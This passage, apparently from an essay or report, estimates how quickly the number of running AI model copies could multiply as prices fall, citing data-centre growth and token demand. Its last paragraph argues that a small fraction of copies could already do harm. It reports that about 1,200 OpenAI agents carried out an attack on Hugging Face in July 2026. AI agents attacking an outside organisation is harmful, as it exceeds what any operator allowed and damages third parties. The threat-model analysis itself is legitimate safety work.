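| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000-fold | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.6 years |

These times are rough estimates, because prices don't exactly track the number of copies that the available chips can run. A price can fall because a company accepts a smaller profit, for example. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has also doubled about every seven months since August 2024, which allows more copies even at the same cost per task. But Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, a company that wants to run many more copies of a new model has to take chips from other uses.

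Even before prices fall, the remaining copies may be enough to do harm. A thousandth of several hundred million is several hundred thousand, and about 1,200 OpenAI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.
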